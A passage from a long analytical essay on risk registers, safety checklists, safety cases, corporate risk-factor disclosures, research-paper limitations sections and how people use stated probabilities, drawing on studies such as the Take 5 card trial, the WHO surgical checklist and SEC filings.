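The three then ran an experiment with 53 project groups, reported in *The communicative effect of risk identification on project success* (2014). They tested risk identification alone and found that it improved both the groups' measured results and the members' own view of their success. Communication between members played a crucial part. The University of Groningen's *Dialogue on risk effects of project risk management on project success* (2011), a summary of de Bakker's dissertation, specifies that the benefit came when groups discussed the risks they identified. This is compatible with Jørgensen's finding that developers who listed more risks were, if anything, more optimistic, because he measured their forecasts and not their finished work.

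An experiment of this size can reliably detect only fairly large effects. With 26 groups in each of two conditions, for example, the difference would have to be about 0.8 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. Small experiments that do find an effect also tend to overestimate it. Still, a comparison of randomly assigned groups is better evidence than another survey of managers, and it suggests that much of the benefit comes before anyone rates a risk or names its owner. If so, a manager who fills in the register alone would miss much of the benefit. At the food company, only the project's managers and the chairs of its workgroups took part in identifying risks, and the users did not know it was happening.

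### A card before every task

Some employers ask workers to declare risks many times a week by filling in a card, commonly called a "Take 5", before starting a task. *Should We Cut the Cards?* (Havinga and colleagues, 2022) studied a construction project where the card had 11 boxes to tick, including whether the worker felt safe to do the job, and a table for hazards and precautions. On the strictest reading, company policy required over 2,000 cards a month. Workers handed in about 100, and usually nobody else read them.

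The researchers arranged with the site's managers to vary the rules on using the cards. After three months of observation, the site began a period of intensive use, during which the 30 to 40 workers submitted about 101 cards a day. The managers then made the cards optional, and the number fell to about 9 a day. Next they banned the cards, and finally they made them optional again, after which workers submitted 11 a day. Throughout, a researcher watched the work and noted signs of attention to hazards, such as checking equipment or looking out for colleagues.

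None of these signs changed with the number of cards. Workers sometimes changed their plans, such as by going back for a different tool, but the researcher never saw anyone do so because of a card. Many filled in their cards before they reached the site. One had completed a whole booklet in advance, another joked about doing a card blind, and sometimes one person wrote the cards for a whole group. The cards often listed precautions that nobody took and omitted ones that people did take. Workers tended to say the cards were useful for someone else, such as novices or people doing riskier jobs, but those doing the riskier jobs did not find them useful either.

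During the ban, one crew still filled in cards before a risky job that was new to them, because they wanted to "cover their ass". They had noticed a real uncertainty, but they recorded it to protect themselves from blame. On another day, heavy pipes fell off a crane while the same crew was working, and site managers told them to fill in a card afterwards for the same reason.

Havinga and colleagues go a little too far when they answer "emphatically in the negative" on whether Take 5 improves safety. The trial had too few workers, all at one site, to detect a modest change in the accident rate, and it was too short to show whether the cards gradually teach novices about hazards, so a small benefit remains possible. But supporters have to explain how the cards could prevent accidents without visibly affecting anyone's plans or attention, even when workers had agreed to use them properly.

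### Surgical checklists before and after a mandate

Surgeons have had better results with a checklist, at least at first. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some are routine checks, such as confirming the patient's identity. Others are meant to bring out doubts. For example, the surgeon tells the team about any critical or unexpected steps, and the anaesthetist mentions any concerns about the patient.

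*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared 3,733 operations before a surgical safety checklist was introduced with 3,955 after, at eight hospitals around the world. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%. Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 100,000 operations from the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with a similar number from the three months after. Deaths within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

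The Ontario study's results are consistent with checklists preventing some deaths. The confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, and the observed difference, if real, would mean six fewer deaths per 10,000 operations. However, the study rules out a reduction close to the halving of deaths in the first study for hospitals such as Ontario's.

Part of the gap may come from the first study's weaker design. It had no comparison group, so hospitals may have improved for other reasons or because researchers were watching. Ontario's hospitals also had fewer deaths to prevent. But practice in the first eight hospitals clearly changed. The share of patients who received all six safety measures the researchers tracked, such as antibiotics at the right time, rose from 34% to 57%. Local leaders in those hospitals introduced the checklist and trained the staff.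 In Ontario, hospitals reported near-universal use, but that figure was based on completed checklists, and a nurse can complete one while the surgeon is talking about something else. At the construction site, too, the number of cards per day came close to the target, but the work did not change.

### The Nimrod safety case

Aircraft, railways and chemical plants often need a safety case, a file setting out the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough for its use. On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a hot air duct. The dangerous design was already decades old by the time the manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence in the years before the fire.

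Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the preparation of that file "a lamentable job from start to finish". Many of the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. When BAE Systems presented the task as complete, it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. Such conclusions are easier to reach after an accident, but the gaps in the file were visible beforehand.

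An open hazard declares uncertainty, much like the "to be determined" entries at NASA's 2009 review, where the engineering and safety groups voted no. For the Nimrod, the company did not draw attention to how many hazards it had left open, and the ministry's project team and its independent adviser did not insist on finding out. Haddon-Cave recommended calling safety files "risk cases", so that their writers would look for dangers instead of setting out to prove safety. He also wanted the files to be short, easy to understand and written by the people who operate the equipment.

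### A pandemic on the register

The UK government acted on its national risk assessment, but had described one of the risks too narrowly. In the 2017 edition of the National Risk Register, the public version of that assessment, the government listed pandemic influenza among the most serious threats to the country and estimated that it could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. It listed new infectious diseases separately and expected them to kill up to 100. Covid-19, which was a new infectious disease, killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

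In its first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials planned for each risk around a single "reasonable worst-case scenario", which for pandemics was influenza. They stockpiled antiviral drugs that were useless against a coronavirus. They also planned mainly to cope with large numbers of sick and dying people, and gave too little thought to stopping a disease from spreading.

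Influenza was a reasonable first guess because it had caused three pandemics in the twentieth century. Two dangerous coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had also appeared since 2002, so a government could have asked what it would do about one that spread as easily as influenza. A single scenario gives planners no reason to ask this. It also puts each risk at one point on a grid, so the grid cannot show that a new disease might kill a hundred people or several hundred thousand. *A comparative overview of aggregation methods of a graphical risk assessment* lists this neglect of uncertainty among the frequent criticisms of risk matrices.

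The Inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios for each risk, which is similar to asking forecasters for a probability for every interval. Planners could then look for measures that work in several scenarios. For instance, a system for testing people and tracing their contacts does not depend on knowing which virus will arrive.

### Auditing as ritual, and the case for keeping records

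Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, offers a general explanation for empty paperwork in *The Audit Society* (1997). Outsiders who want assurance about a hospital or a company can rarely inspect the work itself, so auditors check its systems of control, which leave documents behind. Organisations then arrange their activities so that auditors can check them. An audit can thus reassure everyone even if nobody knows whether the work has improved. When something goes wrong, people tend to demand more auditing instead of questioning what it achieves. In a pamphlet, *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), Power added that professionals increasingly manage the risk to their own reputations, which makes them defensive.

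The Take 5 study fits this account closely. In a separate trial that reduced written work permits, site managers told workers to put extra effort into their cards, because they would have no permits to cover them after an accident. Havinga and colleagues call the cards a "social defence", a routine that relieves anxiety about blame. Ontario's near-perfect compliance figures also fit. But Power explains only why a check may become a ritual, not how often it does. The surgical teams in the first eight hospitals also had a form to complete, and more of their patients received the right care.

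Records that change nothing at the time can still be worth keeping, because people forget, and on a long project many leave. The next owner of the fuel tank risk will need to know who suspected the tank and why nobody surveyed the site. Records also let outsiders hold people to account. The Presidential Commission could trace the six waivers of Challenger's launch constraint because NASA had written them down, and Haddon-Cave could count the hazards left open in the Nimrod file. The strategists who kept no notes of their premortems gave up these benefits to avoid leaks.

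This defence applies only to reasonably accurate records. An investigator could learn little from a Take 5 card that someone filled in the day before, listing precautions that nobody took. Fear of blame makes this worse because it gives people a reason to write what will look good later. Workers on the site knew that managers would read their cards after an accident. An employer could ask for fewer records and have someone compare a sample of them with the work. A supervisor who visits the site while the card is current can see within minutes whether the listed precautions are in place.

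## Published risk and limitation statements and how they become boilerplate

A risk register is mainly for the people running a project, but competitors, regulators and opposing lawyers can also read the doubts an organisation publishes, and authors write with those readers in mind. The best-studied example is the annual report that US public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the country's stock market regulator. Since December 2005, most companies have had to include a "risk factors" section on "the most significant factors that make the company speculative or risky".

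Remington Arms, a gun maker, warned in its 2009 report that a long economic downturn could hurt its business, that "weather and other Acts of God" could destroy its stock, and that unknown risks might also do harm. Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*, quote the passage as an example of boilerplate. No event could prove the warning about unknown risks wrong, and any company could print it in any year. Help Net Security's *The corporate risk factor disclosure landscape* describes a review that found such vague and repetitive wording typical of the 50 large companies it covered.

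### Why companies list every risk

Disclosing a risk costs almost nothing and can prevent an expensive lawsuit. Suppose a company's lawyers see a one-in-1,000 chance that a problem will occur and shareholders will sue because they weren't warned. If the lawsuit would cost $20 million and a warning would prevent it, the warning is worth $20,000, and a lawyer can write it in an hour. The same reasoning applies to other risks, and to competitors that hardly face this one. Eric Juergens, a corporate lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*, compares risk factors to "a free insurance policy".

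US law adds to this incentive. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects a company from lawsuits over a forecast that turns out wrong if the company published "meaningful cautionary statements" alongside it. A judge can then dismiss the case early, usually without asking what the managers knew, which spares the company a costly search through its documents. The congressional report on the law says that boilerplate does not qualify, but the law does not define "meaningful", so judges have to decide.

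*Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) examines 144 lawsuits in which a judge ruled on a company's warnings. Judges were less likely to find the warnings inadequate if the risk section was longer than that of the company's closest competitor, or if it named fewer specific people, places and amounts. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of length was associated with a 7.6% lower chance of an unfavourable ruling, and the same increase in vagueness was associated with a 13.7% lower chance. One judge praised Motorola's risk factors as "extensive and specific, extending beyond eight pages". Another court accepted a company's wording because it was "virtually identical" to language that an appeals court had approved. When judges ruled against a company, the most common reason was that it had left out an important risk.

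These are correlations in a small sample, and the vaguer sections may have been better in ways the researchers did not measure. Every company in the sample had also been sued, so the study cannot show whether clear warnings stop shareholders from suing. But a lawyer who reads the same rulings would reasonably advise clients to write longer risk sections with fewer specifics.

The SEC's staff ask for specific wording, and they write to companies whose risk factors they consider inadequate. Yet in a random sample of 200 of these letters, 57 contained a request to add a risk and only seven contained a request to remove one. Companies whose phrasing resembled the rest of their industry's were also slightly less likely to receive a letter. A director at one of the four largest accounting firms told researchers that his firm keeps a database of published risk factors and SEC letters, which it uses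 to help clients write their own risk factors.

A company can still get into legal trouble for a generic warning if the event it warns of has already happened. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle SEC charges over its risk factors. It had told investors that someone might misuse its users' data, although it already knew that a company had passed such data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Shareholders who sued Credit Suisse over its mortgage investments cited an SEC letter that criticised the bank's risk section, and the bank settled for $70 million in 2011. Such cases give companies a reason to update warnings when the facts change, but no reason to delete irrelevant ones.

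### How much a warning can tell a reader

If every company gives a warning, it carries no information. Imagine 2,000 companies, of which 100 (5%) are heading for serious trouble. Suppose 95% of the troubled companies and 95% of the sound ones publish the same warning. That makes 95 troubled companies and 1,805 sound ones, so the chance that a company with the warning is in trouble is

95 / (95 + 1,805) = 5%

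which is what a reader would have guessed without opening the report. Now suppose that 60% of the troubled companies give the warning but only 10% of the sound ones do. The chance becomes

60 / (60 + 190) = 24%

The absence of a warning also becomes informative, because only 40 of the 1,750 companies without one (2.3%) are in trouble. An investor who sells whenever the chance of trouble exceeds 15% would sell in response to this warning but ignore one that every company gives.

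The chance of trouble at a company that publishes a warning cannot exceed the overall rate of trouble divided by the share of companies that warn. If 5% of companies run into trouble and half of all companies publish a warning, a company that warns has at most a 10% chance of trouble, even if every troubled company gave the warning.

No company can fix over-disclosure alone. A sound company that deletes an irrelevant warning takes on a small legal risk, while the benefit goes to readers, who can learn slightly more from the warnings other companies keep. Companies can therefore over-disclose even when no one is dishonest or lazy.

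### What investors learn from risk factors

Real risk sections are more informative than the 95% example because their wording differs, at least on average, when the facts differ. Campbell and colleagues studied reports from the first years of the requirement and counted the words related to risk. Companies that looked riskier on other measures wrote more about risk, and they wrote about the right kinds. Those with more debt, for instance, said more about financial risks.

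Investors could already see a company's debt, however, so the researchers also looked at disclosure beyond what a company's known characteristics would predict. A move from the 25th to the 75th percentile of disclosure was associated with 1.9% higher day-to-day volatility and, over the following year, a 2.5% higher beta, which measures how strongly a share moves with the whole market. Shares also tended to do worse in the days around publication if the section contained more about risk than expected. This timing makes it more plausible that investors were reacting to the report and not to something that happened later.

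The effects are small. A 2.5% increase raises a beta of 1.00 to 1.025, which hardly any investor would notice. Known characteristics of the companies also explained about 80% of the variation in how much they wrote, so investors could have predicted much of it.

Changes to a company's risk disclosures may be more useful than the disclosures themselves. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* finds that companies that updated their risk factors during the year had significantly lower share returns around the filing date than companies that did not. A column in BloombergQuint describes research on annual reports as a whole, in which changes to the wording strongly predicted later share performance but had little immediate effect on prices. Investors had apparently overlooked the changes, which are hard to spot among thousands of old sentences. However, *Changes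 in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* links larger changes in risk disclosures to less uncertainty among investors about how risky a company is.

*The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) tested whether precise wording matters. The researchers used software to measure the share of words in a risk section that were names, places, dates, percentages or sums of money. By this measure, "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" is more specific than a sentence that names neither the region nor the supplier. On average, about five words in 100 were specific, fewer than in the rest of the companies' reports.

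In a study of 14,865 annual reports, share prices moved more, up or down, in the three days around publication when the risk section was more specific. An increase of one standard deviation in specificity was associated with an extra 0.08 percentage points of movement, compared with an average movement of about 4%. Sums of money and dates contributed most to this relationship. To check whether companies with more specific risk sections simply had more volatile share prices, the researchers compared each company's 2006 risk section with its share price movements in 2001 to 2004, before the section existed, and found no relationship.

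Specific wording also seemed to help professional analysts. Morgan Stanley requires its analysts to publish an optimistic and a pessimistic share price alongside their main forecast. If analysts understand a company's risks, a wider gap between those two prices should mean a larger error in the main forecast a year later. Using 627 observations, Hope and colleagues compared companies whose risk sections were in the top and bottom fifths for specificity. The gap predicted the size of the error only for companies with specific sections. Companies that write specifically may be easier to understand for other reasons, and all the analysts worked for one bank. Still, this comparison comes closer to testing whether judgment improved than a study of share price movements does.

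Companies have reasons to stay vague even if specific wording helps readers. Those that spent on research and development were less specific, probably because competitors read annual reports. Specific wording can also deter investors. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* reports experiments in which specific wording made people less willing to invest when it described a risk's consequences, but more willing when it described the causes.

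Much of this evidence comes from the early years of the requirement. In *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, Beatty, Cheng and Zhang compared the periods before and after the 2008 financial crisis and found that the market responded less to unexpected risk disclosures in the later period. This is consistent with disclosures gradually becoming boilerplate, although investors may also have begun to get the same information sooner from other sources.

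### More words and the attempt to cut them

*The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) measured how annual reports changed between 1996 and 2013. The median report grew from 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. The researchers used software to sort the text of 75,991 reports into 150 topics, and three of them accounted for virtually all of the growth: risk factors, internal controls and the valuation of assets. All three grew sharply in the years when new rules on them took effect. Over the whole period, reports also became more repetitive, changed less from year to year, and contained fewer specific details and numbers in proportion to their length.

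Dyer and colleagues found that increases in companies' size, complexity and exposure to lawsuits did not explain the trends. Companies for which a new rule was less relevant often responded with text especially high in boilerplate, apparently because they did not feel free to say in one sentence that they had little to report.

Software of this kind can mistake shared risks for boilerplate. Two airlines should both warn about fuel prices, and their warnings will share many phrases. A report can also gain information while becoming less specific on average. If a risk section grows from 2,000 words with 100 specific details to 3,000 words with 120, someone who reads all of it learns more, but has to read 25 words per detail instead of 20. Hope and colleagues saw this pattern between 2006 and 2011, when companies added specific details to their risk sections but added other words faster.

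In 2020 the SEC tried to reverse the growth of risk factor sections. As JD Supra summarises the new rule, companies must now disclose "material" risks instead of the "most significant" ones, and put generic risks at the end under their own heading. If the section exceeds 15 pages, they must also add a summary. In a February 2026 speech (*SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*), SEC chairman Paul Atkins said that some companies may have cut their sections to under 15 pages, but many more kept the long version and put a summary on top. He said the section grew at many large companies. Atkins now calls risk factors "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". When he voted for the original requirement in 2005, he and his colleagues expected two or three pages on the risks that worried managers most.

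The 2020 rule requires companies with long risk sections to add a summary, but companies can still be sued for leaving out a risk. Writing the summary takes a lawyer a few hours, which costs far less than a lawsuit. Atkins has suggested two changes that would address the incentive to list too many risks more directly. Someone, perhaps the SEC, could publish a standard list of risks that affect nearly every company, such as natural disasters and new laws, and companies could refer to it instead of writing their own. Or the SEC could declare that a company is not liable for failing to mention the effects of widely publicised events that are likely to affect most companies.

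Readers would lose nothing if warnings that every company gives moved to a shared list. Some companies, however, are unusually exposed to a common risk. Geopolitical conflict belongs on any general list, but a manufacturer whose only factory is near a disputed border should say so. If citing the list protected it from lawsuits, it would have less reason to mention the factory. A safe harbour would therefore need an exception for companies that know they are much more exposed than most. The SEC's latest rule proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), from November, does not take up either idea. It deals with pay and leaves the risk-factor rule alone.

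Regulators could also limit how many risks a company lists. If a company could list only ten, in order of importance, including one risk would mean leaving out another, and readers could learn something from its choices. Lawyers would object that the eleventh risk might be the one that happens, so this too would work only if the law protected honest omissions.

### AI as a new risk factor

Company warnings about artificial intelligence have spread quickly. The Conference Board, a business research organisation, reported in *AI Risk Disclosures in the S&P 500* (2025) that 72% of these large US companies disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. The risk they mentioned most often was damage to their reputation. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies and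 found that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024. Many of the disclosures were generic or gave few details about how the company was reducing the risk.

As more companies warn about AI risk, readers can learn less from the mere fact that a company does so. Suppose 5% of large companies will suffer serious harm from AI, and all of them give a warning. When 12% of large companies gave one, seeing a warning could have raised a reader's estimate of that company's chance of harm to 42%. With 72% giving one, the estimate can rise to only 7%. Readers now have to look at what the company says, such as which product depends on which AI supplier.

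Many more companies were using AI in 2025 than in 2023, and a risk that becomes common should appear in more reports, so the increase may not be boilerplate. A better test would compare the warnings of companies that use AI heavily with those of similar companies that hardly use it. If the warnings were the same, investors could learn little from them.

### Limitations sections in research papers

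Companies get into trouble for omitting a risk, whereas a researcher who admits a weakness may give a reviewer grounds to reject the paper. We would therefore expect researchers to disclose too little unless they are required to say more.

*Limitations are not properly acknowledged in the scientific literature* (Ioannidis, 2007) examined 400 papers from 2005 and found that only 17% used any word for limitations when discussing their own work. *All That Glitters Isn't Gold* (ter Riet et al., 2013) found a higher rate in medicine, where 73% of 300 biomedical papers acknowledged at least one limitation, typically three. Only 5% mentioned one in the abstract, which is the only part many people read.

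Authors often know about weaknesses in their research that they leave out of their papers. For *The Hidden Research Paper* (2002), Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet, questioned the contributors to ten papers the journal had published. Many admitted to important weaknesses that did not appear in their paper.

Researchers also tend to report some kinds of limitation more than others. Clarke, Schiavone and Vazire (2023), in *What limitations are reported in short articles in social and personality psychology?*, classified 831 limitations from 440 papers in one journal. About 52% of the papers mentioned doubts about whether the results would apply to other people or settings. Only about 17% mentioned statistical problems, such as a sample too small to give a reliable answer, although psychologists had argued about such problems for much of the previous decade. Admitting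 that a study used only American students is less damaging to a paper than admitting that the result might be a fluke, because nearly everyone's study has a similar weakness and the finding may still be true.

Papers with a separate limitations section reported an average of 2.6 limitations, compared with 1.2 in papers without one. The heading may prompt authors to think of more limitations, or authors with more limitations to report may be more likely to add the heading. The study counted limitations without judging how serious they were, so a paper with three minor limitations would score higher than a paper with one that undermines its conclusion.

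Reviewers can also increase the number of limitation statements. Keserlioglu, Kilicoglu and ter Riet (2019) compared 446 reports of randomised trials as first submitted with the versions that journals published. The average number of sentences acknowledging limitations rose from 2.5 to 3.9. Of the 202 manuscripts that had acknowledged no limitations, 63 acknowledged at least one by publication. However, how cautiously the authors worded their claims hardly changed, although some of the claims may have been cautious enough already.

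AI conferences have gone further and made such statements compulsory. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society. A year later it replaced this with a checklist, which also asks whether authors have discussed their work's limitations. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences on language technology, rejects papers without a limitations section before they reach reviewers. It does not count the section towards the page limit.

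Under such a rule, nearly every published paper has a limitations section, so readers learn as little from its presence as they do from a risk warning that every company publishes. Whether the rule has improved research depends on what authors write in that section and whether they adjust their claims. An author can satisfy the rule by writing that the method was tested only on English text and needs a lot of computing power, but both limitations apply to many papers.

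### The case for making disclosure compulsory

Some economists would expect a disclosure requirement to be unnecessary when readers know that an author has something to disclose and can check what the author says. Milgrom argued in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) that sensible buyers assume the worst of a seller who keeps quiet about quality. Sellers with fairly good products therefore speak up, which makes the silence of the rest look worse, until almost everyone discloses. The argument fails without those two conditions, and a journal reviewer often cannot tell whether an author has hidden a weakness, failed to notice it or had none to report.

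When authors can leave out weaknesses without penalty, those who disclose them are at a disadvantage. Suppose reviewers accept 40% of papers that keep quiet about a certain weakness and 30% of papers that admit it. Each author does better by keeping quiet, even one who would disclose the weakness if everybody did. The managers who kept risks out of their bids because a more confident competitor might win were in the same position. A requirement can help by penalising everyone who keeps quiet, so that those who disclose no longer stand out. It also needs to protect them from being penalised for what they disclose. NeurIPS promises in its checklist guidelines to instruct reviewers specifically not to penalise honesty about limitations.

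The corporate evidence gives this argument some support. Companies also have strong reasons to hide bad news, yet after 2005 their compulsory risk sections reflected the risks they faced, and investors responded to them. Requiring companies to describe risks could also make managers more willing to say what they expect. Huang, Shen and Zang (2018), in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*, point out that a compulsory risk section may count as "meaningful cautionary language" and so protect the forecasts a company publishes.

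A required limitation statement is most likely to be informative if authors cannot copy it from another paper. "Our sample was small" would fit thousands of papers. If a journal instead asked how each limitation affects the conclusion, researchers reporting a trial with 20 patients in each group would have to write something like "We had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if it was about 0.9 standard deviations or larger, so the drug may still have a smaller but worthwhile effect." Reviewers can check that sentence against the rest of the paper and send the paper back if its abstract says that the drug does not work.

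## What readers do with stated uncertainty

A journal can require authors to explain how a small trial limits their conclusion, but a doctor may misread the explanation or not face a decision that depends on it. A true and specific statement of uncertainty improves a choice only if readers understand it and it could lead them to choose differently. It could also do harm if readers stop trusting an author for admitting doubt, or trust the author too much because of it.

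### Salting the roads

Weather forecasts are useful for testing this because people can make dozens of decisions in an hour and researchers can calculate the best choice each time. In *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information* (2006), Roulston, Bolton and colleagues asked 51 students to run a company that salts a city's roads. The company received 30,000 tokens for a 30-night month, and salting cost 1,000 tokens a night. If students left the roads unsalted and the temperature fell below freezing, they paid a penalty of between 2,000 tokens on a Saturday and 10,000 on a Wednesday. They played three months, and the researchers paid them a dollar for every 1,000 tokens left at the end of one month, chosen at random.

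Under the cost-loss rule, a student should salt on a Wednesday if the chance of freezing exceeds 10%, but on a Saturday only if it exceeds 50%. Every student saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. One group knew only that the forecasts were off by about 2°F on average. Another got a separate margin of error for each night, with a two-thirds chance that the temperature would fall within it. The last group got the nightly margin and the probability of freezing.

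Suppose the forecast is 35°F, three degrees above freezing. If the margin of error is 1°F, the chance of freezing is about 0.1% and salting wastes money. If it is 3°F, the chance is 16% and the student should salt. Someone who knows only the average error would put the chance at about 7% in both cases and wouldn't salt in either.

| Information besides the forecast | Students | Expected profit per month | Actual profit per month |
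|---|---|---|---|
| Average error only | 17 | 14,180 | 14,530 |
| Nightly margin of error | 19 | 15,590 | 14,530 |
| Nightly margin and probability of freezing | 15 | 15,840 | 14,690 |

Expected profit is what a student's decisions would earn on average, given the true chances of freezing, which the researchers knew because they had generated the weather. Students with the nightly margin had a 10% higher expected profit than those without it. They also took less risk, with about 31% lower variance in their profits. Adding the probability of freezing made no significant difference, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

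The actual profits were nearly the same in all three groups. Everyone faced the same 90 nights, and salting whenever the forecast was within 2°F of freezing would have matched the choices of a perfect profit-maximiser on all but 11 of them. Actual profits therefore depended heavily on whether it froze on a few nights. Expected profit is a fairer measure of the decisions, but a real road manager would see only the actual results and might conclude after three months that the extra information was useless.

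*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) reports three experiments with a similar game. Salting cost $1,000 and the penalty was always $6,000, so players should have salted whenever the chance of freezing exceeded about 17%. Players who saw probabilities salted more often above that threshold and less often below it. Players given advice on whether to salt, but no probability, did no better than those given an ordinary forecast. Giving players both advice and probabilities led to the best decisions in this article, but in an earlier conference abstract by the same researchers, *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011), advice added nothing to the probabilities.

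Surprisingly, advice alone did not help, even though the same threshold applied to everyone, possibly because good advice often looks wrong. If the chance of freezing is 20%, a player should salt, but four times out of five the roads would have stayed clear anyway. Players who see only the word "salt" may count those nights as false alarms, because they lack the 20% figure that would lead them to expect such nights. Consistent with this explanation, players with ordinary forecasts grew reluctant to salt when the forecasts became less accurate, and probabilities weakened this effect.

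LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, found that uncertainty estimates also helped non-experts with other hypothetical weather and climate decisions, though the most effective format varied. Real warnings are a harder test than hypothetical decisions. He notes that 40% of residents under mandatory evacuation orders stayed home as Hurricane Ike approached in 2008, although officials had warned them of "certain death". A better forecast would not change the fact that some people cannot afford to leave or have nowhere to go.

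### What people understand by "likely"

Many organisations state uncertainty in words. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency gave its analysts 34 terms for probability and told them not to use percentages. Supporters of words argue that a number suggests more precision than an analyst has. Analysts also have an incentive to use words, because they can decide afterwards what "likely" meant. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) cites research that calls this "elastic redefinition". Forecasts stated in words also can't be given a Brier score unless people first agree on what number each word stands for.

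Some organisations have tried to standardise the meanings of probability words. The table compares official lists from the US Director of National Intelligence and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) with the average meanings people gave the same words in studies reviewed by Mosteller and Youtz (1990).

| Term | Average reading | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 85% | 80–95% | 90–100% |
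| Likely | 69% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Unlikely | 16% | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 8% | 5–20% | 0–10% |

Under official definitions, an event with a 60% chance is "likely" for a US intelligence analyst but not for a climate scientist writing for the IPCC. These definitions can also differ from ordinary usage. On average, readers take "very likely" to mean a probability below the IPCC's minimum for the term, and "unlikely" to mean one below the lowest probability for which US analysts should use the word.

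*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) asked people in 24 countries what probabilities they thought the panel's statements conveyed. Their answers were generally closer to 50% than the panel intended. Readers who make this error underestimate how sure the scientists are when they see "very likely" and overestimate the risk when they see "very unlikely". Printing the numerical range next to the word brought readers' answers closer to the intended meaning, and it saves them from looking up the word in a separate table.

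Organisations could also choose ranges that match how people already use the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built word lists this way in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, and people understood them better than the lists used by the IPCC and by US and British intelligence bodies. Even in a good list, each word still covers a range of probabilities. If a precaution is worth buying only when the chance of harm is above 70%, a reader who learns only that the chance is between 55% and 80% still doesn't know whether to buy it.

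### When officials receive percentages

Friedman and colleagues tested the fear that numerical probabilities would make decision-makers too bold. They gave 208 US and foreign national security officials, mostly military officers, three imaginary proposals: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces. Some officials read the analysts' probabilities as words and others as percentages. All of them rated their support for acting, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales. Another 1,458 people did the same online.

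Online, readers who saw percentages supported acting less than those who saw words, by an average of 0.45 points. Among the officials the average drop was only 0.10 points, which was not significant. Just one of the nine versions of the proposals showed a significant difference among them, and that could easily have been chance. But when a separate sample of 199 officials read only that version, a hostage rescue with middling odds, those who saw percentages were again more cautious. Their support for acting averaged 4.52, compared with 5.33 for those who saw words, and their support for waiting averaged 4.11, compared with 3.14.

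The words and numbers may not have meant the same thing to readers, which could explain some of the caution. In the middling version, analysts thought it "likely" (65%) that the hostages were at a certain compound. If they were, it was "very likely" (80%) that soldiers could bring them out alive. Multiplying the percentages gives a 52% chance of success, while multiplying the average readings of the words in the table gives 59%. The gap is wider for the chance of killing or wounding civilians, which was "unlikely" in words and 35% in numbers. People usually take "unlikely" to mean about 16%. A diagram showed the order of the seven terms, so readers may have adjusted their interpretations, but those who saw words probably thought the raid was safer than those who saw numbers did.

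Percentages may have helped readers understand what the analysts meant. The experiment can't show that they led to better decisions, because the proposals were fictional and had no correct answer, and refusing to send soldiers can also be a mistake. Both versions stated that the analysts' judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information. Without that reminder, the percentages might have looked more authoritative.

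Using numbers may also worsen writers' own estimates. Officials who estimated probabilities scored 14% worse with numbers than with words, mainly because they gave extreme answers more often. The difference was not significant among the better half of estimators, and training may reduce it. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found that two minutes of training improved national security officials' judgments.

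### Does admitting uncertainty destroy trust?

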